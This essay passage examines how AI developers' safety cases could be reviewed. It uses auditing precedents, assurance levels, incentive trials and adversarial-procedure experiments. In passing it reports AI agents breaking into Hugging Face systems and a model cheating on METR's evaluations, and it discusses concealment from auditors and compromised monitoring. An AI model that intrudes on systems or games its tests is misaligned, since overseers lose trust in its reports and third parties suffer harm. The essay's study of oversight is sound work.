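An appointed opponent may not look very hard. Someone injured by an AI system would keep reading through months of log files, but a consultant on a fixed fee is paid the same whether or not they find a problem. If the developer makes the appointment, it will probably prefer someone reasonable, and a consultant who hopes for more work will try to seem reasonable. An opponent can also appear diligent without causing trouble by filing many minor objections, such as complaints about undefined terms.

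Paying for confirmed defects would give the opponent a stake in finding them, but the payments would have to be large. Barrett and colleagues' review took about four person-months. If an opponent who did that much work had a 5% chance of finding a defect that mattered, the reward would have to equal 80 person-months' pay to make the effort worthwhile. Adding a flat fee wouldn't help, because the opponent would keep it even without searching. If better access raised the chance to 20%, the necessary reward would fall to 20 person-months' pay. A board can therefore motivate an opponent for much less money by sharing more of the files.

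Paying the opponent for each defect would reward long lists of minor objections, such as complaints about undefined terms. The board should pay only for a defect that would change the decision or the conditions attached to it. Because this rule gives the opponent a reason to exaggerate, the developer needs a right of reply before the board confirms any defect. The developer could fund the fee, but whoever makes the decision should set it and choose the opponent, so that the developer cannot pick a lenient one.

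No payment scheme can make up for missing facts. An opponent in a lawsuit usually brings facts of their own, but an appointed opponent starts with the same folder as the reviewer, which doesn't include the second run of the task suite. The appointed opponent therefore needs a right to demand documents, worded broadly enough to cover those that nobody outside the developer knows exist. A demand for "every run of this suite, with the computing records for the period" would cover the second run, but a demand for "the results you relied on" would not.

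If the opponent has no legal power to compel an answer and the developer won't produce the records, the decider can still draw an adverse inference and refuse approval. This does not help when a developer hands over incomplete computing records and says they are complete, which is the kind of misreporting that Shin's result excludes.

The opponent also needs someone neutral to persuade. When a court hears one side in secret, it sometimes appoints a special advocate or an amicus (a lawyer who assists the court) to argue against that side, and a judge with no interest in the outcome then decides. If the developer's own board decides, the opponent can win the argument and the board can still release the model on schedule. A regulator or an independent panel would be better placed to judge, but it would have to define beforehand what counts as a confirmed defect. Otherwise the developer and the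 opponent will fight over the definition too, when the release date is near and a large payment depends on it.

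## The case for auditing against fixed standards

A developer and its critics will argue much less over what counts as a defect if an industry-wide standard has already defined it. Financial auditors have such standards. They check a company's accounts against published accounting rules, follow published auditing rules, and risk being sued or losing their licence if they skip the work. Supporters of auditing think these arrangements make an outsider's judgement reliable without a contest between the developer and its critics.

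Supporters of fixed standards can point to financial auditing as a large precedent, because it works much like a confidential review of a safety case. A financial auditor reads ledgers and contracts that the public never sees, and the company under audit supplies most of them. No competitor or cheated customer takes part. Investors get a short opinion at the end and rely on it when they buy shares.

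### How a financial audit works

Accounts contain many implied claims. When a company lists $40 million of goods in its warehouses, its managers imply that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that they are worth $40 million and that the figure leaves nothing out. Auditors call these claims management's assertions, and plan tests for any that could be badly wrong. Counting boxes in the warehouse is good evidence that the goods exist, but not that the company owns them.

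The same exercise works on a safety case. The hypothetical developer reports that its model failed the long tasks in the suite. This implies that the runs took place, that the scores are correct, that the developer has listed every run, and that it tested the version it plans to release. An auditor would write down all four assertions and choose a test for each before judging the argument.

Auditing standards also require an attitude called professional scepticism. The auditor assumes neither that the managers are honest nor that they are lying, and looks for evidence either way. This is milder than Leveson's advice to set out to show that the system is unsafe. But the standards require auditors to document their tests and the results, so a supervisor or a court can check later whether they did the work.

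Some of the best evidence comes from people the company doesn't control. To check a bank balance, the auditor writes to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. The fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, was exposed in June 2020 when two Philippine banks that supposedly held €1.9 billion for it said that it was not their client. Fewer outsiders can confirm an AI developer's claims. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power the developer rented, and a testing contractor could confirm which reports it delivered. But perhaps nobody outside the company has a copy of its internal logs or its staff survey.

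Auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they also test its controls, the routines meant to prevent or catch mistakes. If two managers must approve every payment above $10,000, the auditor picks some payments and looks for both approvals. When the controls work, the auditor can do fewer checks on the payments themselves. A valuable control at an AI developer would be a register that automatically records every test run. The auditor could start a few runs unannounced and check whether the register lists them.

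Near the end of the audit, the managers sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. Under international auditing standards, this letter can't replace other evidence, but an auditor who can't get it must decline to give an opinion. The letter is useful because a manager who knows about a hidden record has to either disclose it or lie in writing. An AI developer's attestation could have the same effect if there were a penalty for a false one.

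Auditors and reviewers give opinions at two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and the reviewer states only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. A reader who doesn't know the convention could easily mistake the weaker opinion for the stronger one.

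### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple formula to think about how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a serious error and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also fail to catch it. The auditor can't change inherent or control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more or better.

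For example, an auditor might accept an audit risk of 5% and put inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. There is then a 40% chance that a serious error gets past the company, so detection risk can be at most 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. This means the auditor's tests have to catch seven of every eight such errors. If the controls don't work at all, control risk rises to 100%, and the tests have to catch fifteen of every sixteen.

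An audit risk of 5% understates how often a clean opinion is wrong. With the original figures, out of 100 such audits, 60 would be of sound accounts, 35 would find a serious error and 5 would miss one. If auditors refuse a clean opinion whenever they find an error, they would issue 65 clean opinions, of which 5, or nearly 8%, would be wrong.

The formula also applies to safety cases, but it is easy to misuse. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses an error *that the company has already missed*. If the invented developer's safety team underestimated the model because weak tools limited its performance, an auditor who uses the same tools will almost certainly underestimate it too. Detection risk is then close to 100%, and with the same inherent and control risks, audit risk is close to 40%, no matter how carefully the auditor scores the tasks.

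It is also unclear what numbers to put in. Financial auditors often just grade the risks as high, moderate or low, but they can learn from a long record of failed companies and corrected accounts. AI auditors have hardly any record of safety cases that turned out to be wrong.

### Why missing records are harder to find than wrong ones

An auditor tests whether the records are accurate by checking ledger entries against other documents, for example a recorded sale against the contract and the delivery note. A random sample of the ledger has a known chance of including a wrong entry, but no sample, however large, can include a missing one.

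To test whether records are complete, the auditor has to start from other evidence and work back to them. They might take a delivery note and look for the matching sale, or look for gaps in a numbered series of invoices. They might also check whether any payments in January were for debts the company should have listed in December. These tests all need a second set of traces, and they fail if the person who left out the record also controlled those traces.

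The invented developer's unreported second run could have left a gap in the job numbers, a charge on the computing bill, or messages in which engineers discussed the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts a lot of weight on compute accounting, which means tracking computing power closely enough to notice any use the company hasn't explained. This seems promising for large training runs, but a second run of a test suite would use far less computing power, and its cost could easily fall within the normal variation of the monthly bill.

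*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if the company refuses access without a good reason, and cites financial auditing standards as a precedent. Those standards are a little milder, because an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without assuming that the missing evidence is bad. Either outcome is serious enough for a company that needs audited accounts to sell its shares, but it would hurt an AI developer only if a regulator, an insurer or a board refused to proceed without a clean opinion.

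### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts limited and reasonable assurance into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper's cost figures are its own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents, attestations | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
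| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
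| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to its January 2026 assessment, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, with some investment, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

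These levels would help readers because an auditor who states one also discloses what nobody has tested. At AAL-1, an auditor would largely take the invented developer's word that it ran its suite once. The proposal's sample conclusion at this level, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", is worded negatively, as limited-assurance conclusions are.

An AAL-2 auditor might discover the second run, since auditors at this level should be able to catch cherry-picked results. But the sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". An auditor could repeat the reported run exactly, get the same scores and truthfully write that sentence without learning of the second run. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to search the logs for other runs or repeat the suite with better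 tools.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct assessment of one part of it, which the proposal calls an abstraction error. For example, they might approve the public version of a model while an internal version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards, or test a configuration that the developer changes a week later. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore assess the whole company, and their opinions would lapse when the underlying assumptions stopped holding. This matters for the invented claim because the model is most likely to finish a three-day project without help when it is used inside the company, where the tools are best.

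### Checking a company against its own promises

In a narrower kind of audit, an outsider checks only whether the company has kept its own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this could work. By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Two of the companies, Anthropic and G42 (based in Abu Dhabi), had committed to having outsiders review their compliance.

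Frameworks are often too vague to check as written. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether each is in place, or into a list of processes and grade how mature each one is. For instance, a promise to test models thoroughly could become a rule that the head of testing signs a report on the final version of the model at least five days before release. The reviewer can then check the signature and the date.

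They also describe three packages of increasing ambition. In the minimalist one, a Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) reviews, on no fixed schedule, documents such as organisation charts and published policies. The company announces that a review took place and doesn't delay anything, whatever the result. In the comprehensive package, an accounting firm and subject experts examine technical systems and interview staff every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

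The minimalist package would be of very little use to people outside the company, and might mislead them. People who hear that a Big Four firm reviewed a developer's safety practices will probably assume the firm was satisfied.

A more thorough compliance review could reveal information that the developer's managers lack. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management, although others may censor themselves. They also cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can therefore have legitimate security reasons for limiting what reviewers see.

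### Compliance without safety

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from adequacy, which is whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A company can comply fully with its framework even if its safety argument is wrong.

Suppose the invented developer's framework requires a task suite, a log review and a staff survey before each release. The developer completes all three, and an auditor confirms the dates and signatures and issues a clean report. All three pieces of evidence still depend on the same weak tools, but the audit would not reveal this because the framework, which the developer wrote, does not require better ones. Homewood and colleagues also mention that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already released, so a company could remain compliant while the whole industry became less careful.

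The natural response is for outsiders to write a demanding standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors apply criteria drawn from regulation, international standards and industry practice as well as from companies' own commitments, but it acknowledges that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough yet. For example, AI auditors have no consensus on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit, whereas financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to matter, often around 5% of pre-tax profit.

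Until such criteria exist, the proposal would let auditors choose their own methods and measures and widen the inquiry as they go. It also suggests that they register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which gives each audit a fixed standard even if the industry has none. This is sensible, but it makes the auditor much more like an investigating reviewer.

The lack of fixed standards also weakens professional liability. A court can find a financial auditor negligent partly because published standards describe what a competent auditor would have done. If no standard specifies how much effort an auditor should put into getting a model to complete a three-day project, it is difficult to fault one who tried for one afternoon. Expert witnesses could testify about common practice, but there is little of it so far.

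### What happened when factories paid their auditors

Even clear standards may not be enough if the auditor depends on the company. Since 1996, many highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. At least on paper, the factories must meet numerical legal limits, the reports follow a set format, and auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

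But the factories chose and paid the auditors. The factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them in it for two years. The new system had four parts:

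- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could never audit the plants in the study themselves.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

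Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

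The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of the plants just below the dust limit, while the engineers' readings put only 14% there. Among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new one. The same firms reported more honestly when someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

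The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, which suggests the pay incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They also warn that the engineers and auditors might have started to collude if the system had lasted longer than two years.

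The trial is strong evidence that set criteria and the threat of losing a licence do not make auditors honest when the client can choose a different auditor. But it concerns only the accuracy of measurements, which an engineer can check by taking another reading at the same chimney. There is no comparable instrument for checking whether a safety argument follows from its evidence.

### Who inspects the auditors

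After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. Its inspectors record a "Part I.A" deficiency when an auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts were right.

Inspectors find such deficiencies often. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 46% across all firms in the 2023 inspections and about 39% in 2024. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors select audits largely by risk, so these rates probably overstate the problem among audits in general. Even so, auditors regularly sign opinions without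 enough evidence, despite working in a mature profession with detailed standards.

The Big Four do much better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in 2025, a drop the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

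*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, raises the possibility that the inspectors became more lenient instead, though it describes this as speculative. Had the earlier trend continued, the combined rate would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately challenge draft findings before publication. The PCAOB's penalties against auditors also fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

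An outsider can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspections got weaker, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. Adding an inspector to check the auditor has therefore left the public with another confidential review to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. That body could have the same problem.

### Remedies for a field with few reviewers

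Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few people are qualified to audit a frontier AI developer, and many of them own shares in one or recently worked for one. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest might leave a regulator with only one candidate. Auditors also need a long time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases. A regulator could keep most of the benefit of random assignment by choosing a qualified reviewer for several years and not letting the developer dismiss them.

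Central payment would be easier to apply to AI audits, because it would work even with a single reviewer. Whoever pays has to cover the cost of the work, and publishing the fee would help readers judge whether it does. If a developer paid $100,000 for an audit reported as reaching AAL-2, readers could suspect, as the researchers did in Gujarat, that the auditor had skipped some of the tests.

Some of the usual rules on independence would have to change. In other professions, an audit firm that gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client often raises concern, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly avoid this. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher threshold. It also proposes letting a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions in an audit but not lead it. It cites evidence from finance that audits improve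 when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, a rule that would cost almost nothing to adopt.

Back-checks are also affordable because the second team repeats only a sample of the work. That team could come from a university or a government laboratory that never competes for audits, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat. The developer would have to keep the exact model and tools available for the second team. The team can't assume this will happen, since OpenAI withdrew the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

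A second team can reproduce a test score more easily than a judgement about missing evidence. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that might help. Whoever hires a monitor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the developer's cooperation, a regulator could remove a known test run from the safety case and see whether the reviewer asks for it.

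## The case against relying on confidential review

A regulator could secretly remove a test run from a safety case to learn whether the reviewer looks for missing evidence, but everyone else would have to take the regulator's word for the result. Sceptics think such remedies only give the public another confidential process to trust. They think a public decision, such as whether to allow the release of a dangerous system, should not rest on evidence that outsiders can't see, however capable the reviewer is.

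The argument works even if most reviewers are good, as long as outsiders can't tell which ones are. Suppose one safety case in five is unsound. A careful reviewer approves every sound case and catches 90% of the unsound ones, while a careless reviewer approves everything. If readers know the reviewer is careful, an approval lowers the chance that the case is unsound from 20% to about 2%. If they think the reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless, an approval lowers it only to about 12%. Even if the reviewer did excellent work, readers can't give it full credit without seeing some of it.

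Sceptics also care about who bears the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours confidential audits, acknowledges that the people most affected by AI systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

### The Nimrod sign-off

An independent adviser approved the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the crash, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company that, as The Independent noted, had been part of the ministry before privatisation.

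BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot pipes, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 as "Tolerable".

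Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

The Nimrod case suggests that outsiders can learn very little from a reviewer's signature. QinetiQ's approval looked like the result of a real review until the crash led to an inquiry. The case is only weak evidence against confidential review by an able reviewer, because an adviser who read the reports would probably have noticed the open hazards.

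The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed the problem sooner, but Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few staff at their base knew the safety case existed. The ministry could have shown it to them without publishing it. He wanted operators to have a major role in writing future safety cases, and the cases to be short and accessible, with their "workings visible on the outside". He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

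### Who approves the reviewer's report

Even a reviewer who reads everything may not be free to tell the public what they found. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

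METR's own tests were inconclusive. Its estimates of the length of task the model could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. METR therefore relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared when it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. If those scores had stayed private, OpenAI could have used its right to block that conclusion.

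A developer's veto over what an auditor publishes mainly makes omissions harder to interpret. When METR's post doesn't mention a risk, readers can't tell whether METR had nothing to report or OpenAI blocked what it wrote. METR's favourable conclusions are still as informative as they would have been without the veto, if METR wrote only what it believed.

The August report by METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident had different terms, which Greenblatt and his two METR colleagues describe in some detail.

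| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Hugging Face report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's powers | Approve the post; block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Set the dates in scope; redact any non-public information |
| What the reviewers were free to publish | Parts that depended only on public information | The same, plus the general scope and terms of the work |
| Changes after OpenAI's comments | None to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
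| How readers learn about the limits | A note on independence | A description of the terms, notes on redactions, and a summary statement |

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They also admitted worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

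Critics argued that nobody should call such a report independent. OpenAI could remove material it didn't want published, and the investigators needed its goodwill to get access to the next incident. Some critics praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI, which they thought was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. They wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

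Developers and news outlets use the label "independent" without giving the terms of the review. OpenAI promised "an independent report" in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Fortune called METR and Redwood "independent research firms" in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The critics are right that the investigators did not fully control the scope or the final text. They go too far if they mean that OpenAI wrote the conclusions, because the investigators did their own analysis and published findings that embarrassed the company. But the investigators' admission about judgement calls supports the critics, because readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

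### Why publishing everything would not be enough

Defenders of confidential review reply that full publication would be dangerous and often not very useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately secret and require expertise to interpret. It also notes that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

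The Hugging Face transcripts illustrate both problems. They record how AI agents broke into real systems, so some of them could help an attacker. They are also so long and numerous that few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the analysis even if OpenAI had published everything. As QinetiQ showed, people with access to a report don't necessarily read it.

Sceptics can answer that publication helps even if only a few people can and will read the evidence. Barrett and colleagues had very little contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as a highly skilled human to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers needed no confidential access to counter this with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers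 without any stealth.

But the reviewers also had to guess at basic facts. The published text did not define "severe harm", specify which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system, or explain whether "internal deployment" might include all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. They still think developers should routinely publish their safety cases.

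Open review is therefore most useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. Outsiders usually can't confirm that the evidence is accurate, but they may recognise that something is missing. If the invented developer publicly claimed that it ran its task suite only once, the former employee who had heard about the second run could contradict it. In a confidential review, this person might never learn of the claim.

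### What readers can infer from a partly secret review

One compromise is partial open review, in which the developer publishes its claims and reasoning but shows the sensitive evidence only to the reviewer. Readers can then judge whether the conclusion would follow if the evidence were as described, but they can't tell whether the description is accurate or complete. For example, if the hypothetical developer described its tools, anyone could object that the task suite, the logs and the survey all depend on them. Someone other than the developer should decide beforehand which kinds of material stay secret. Otherwise the developer can publish the strongest parts of its argument and withhold the rest.

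The reviewer can also publish a list of what they could not check. For instance, Greenblatt and his colleagues disclosed that their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication. They also had only OpenAI's word that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Readers may infer that any conclusion that depends on these points is conditional, but not that OpenAI hid anything.

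If a point isn't on such a list, the reviewer may have checked it or never thought of it. A better list would cover every claim in the safety case and show whether the reviewer tested it, took the developer's word for it or had no way to assess it. The developer must not be able to edit the list, or an omission could also mean that the developer removed the item.

Reviewers can also comment on redactions, as the investigators did in the August report's summary statement. Readers may infer from the statement that the investigators thought the unmarked redactions would not change the conclusions. The statement is informative because it was meant to reveal whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. But it doesn't cover questions outside the investigation's scope or records that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

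The marked redactions in that report are harder to interpret. According to one note, OpenAI removed some context about the training and use of the main model to protect its intellectual property. Readers learn the topic and the reason, but not whether the missing context would make the model look more or less dangerous.

METR has also commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions. Ideally, a reviewer would say which conclusion each redaction affects and whether the hidden material strengthens or weakens it. Sometimes this would reveal too much, for example that a particular safeguard had failed. The reviewer could then say only that the redaction matters, and readers should be less confident in the conclusion without assuming the worst.

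A right to publish dissent lets readers learn something from a reviewer's silence. Suppose the reviewer finds a serious problem in one safety case out of five and publicly objects to 80% of those. If the reviewer raises no objection, the chance that they found a serious problem falls from 20% to about 5%. If the reviewer fears losing access and objects to only 20% of those cases, silence lowers the chance only to about 17%. If the reviewer has no right to object publicly, the chance stays at 20%.

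A reviewer's dissent need not reveal secrets. "We do not think the evidence supports this conclusion" would give a regulator or journalist reason to ask why. But a reviewer who is free to publish, as METR is under its October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, could still hold back for fear of discouraging developers from inviting outside reviewers. Readers could infer more from silence if the reviewer had access for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short.

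## Does an opponent bring out more when one side holds the facts?

A reviewer who is free to dissent still has to find grounds for dissent. People disagree about whether an opponent appointed and paid to attack the safety case would find more than an impartial investigator. Psychologists and economists have studied versions of this question in the laboratory since the early 1970s. None of the experiments used a safety case, and most of the subjects were students, but the experimenters could control what each participant knew, which nobody can do in a real review.

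### Law students who paid for facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the common claim that partisans find more facts than neutral investigators. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend in a tavern fight. The only issue was whether he had acted in justified self-defence.

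Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenters, using points they would otherwise keep. Each fact cost more than the last, to imitate the rising effort of a real investigation. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of them were partisans, who represented a client and believed that their pay depended partly on winning. The other half were neutrals, whose job was to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. All of them knew whether the opposing attorney was a partisan or a neutral. The experimenters also set the share of a student's purchased facts that favoured that student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

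Partisans searched harder than neutrals only when most of the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured them, partisans bought 26 on average, while neutrals bought about 20. When 75% favoured them, partisans bought about 18 and neutrals about 23, though this difference could have been chance. Pairs of partisans did not present more facts to the judge than pairs of neutrals. They presented 18 or 19 different facts between them, compared with about 20 for neutrals, and this difference could also have been chance.

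The procedures did differ in how much they tilted the evidence. The table shows roughly what share of the facts favoured one side, both among those the attorneys found and among those the judge received. In the third column, that side is the one with the partisan attorney.

| Favourable facts found | Judge hears two neutrals | Judge hears a partisan and a neutral | Judge hears two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
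| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

A developer who faces a neutral reviewer is in the position of the partisan in the third column, and the evidence tilts its way every time. Replacing the neutral reviewer with an opponent removes the tilt when the evidence is balanced, and reverses it when most of the evidence favours the developer. But an opponent doesn't help when most of the evidence is unfavourable. The judge then sees 36% favourable facts instead of 33%, because a partisan with a weak case searches hard whoever is on the other side. This counts against using an opponent, since a board most needs to recognise systems with mostly unfavourable evidence. At 36%, though, the judge would still see which way the evidence points.

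Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the extra searching that helps the weaker side. If the first facts found are unrepresentative, the searching corrects for that, but if they are representative, it leads the judge to underestimate the stronger side's case.

Partisans also slanted their evidence a little less when they faced another partisan. On a scale where 1 means that an attorney slanted the evidence as far as possible, they averaged about 0.85 against a partisan and 0.95 against a neutral. Lind and colleagues guessed that students in a direct contest became so competitive that they misread some unfavourable facts as favourable and passed them on. *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on this research, suggests instead that an attorney who expects the other side to raise an awkward fact may prefer to raise it first, as defence lawyers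 often do with a client's criminal record. If this is right, a developer that expected an opponent to learn about the second run of its task suite would have a reason to disclose it, but would lose that reason if the opponent had no way to find out.

Diamond and Zeisel also objected that each student had only one case to win or lose. A busy lawyer who found bad early evidence might give up and work on a more promising case, and so might a consultant with several safety reviews in progress. An even bigger limitation for a confidential review is that all the students could buy the same facts at the same prices. No attorney could make a fact unavailable, whereas the developer under review controls which facts can be obtained.

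### Bias, and what people like

In another experiment, the same team tested part of Fuller's worry that a person who hears a case from one source settles on a theory too early. According to Diamond and Zeisel, the experimenters biased half of their subjects by reading them a series of cases in which the kind of act in question was usually unlawful. All the subjects then heard 50 short factual statements, 25 suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and 25 suggesting the opposite. Some heard all 50 from a single presenter, while others heard the statements favouring the defendant from a defence presenter and the rest from a prosecutor.

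The initial bias influenced verdicts more when there was a single presenter. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisans tell them but are less skeptical when one apparently balanced person tells them everything.

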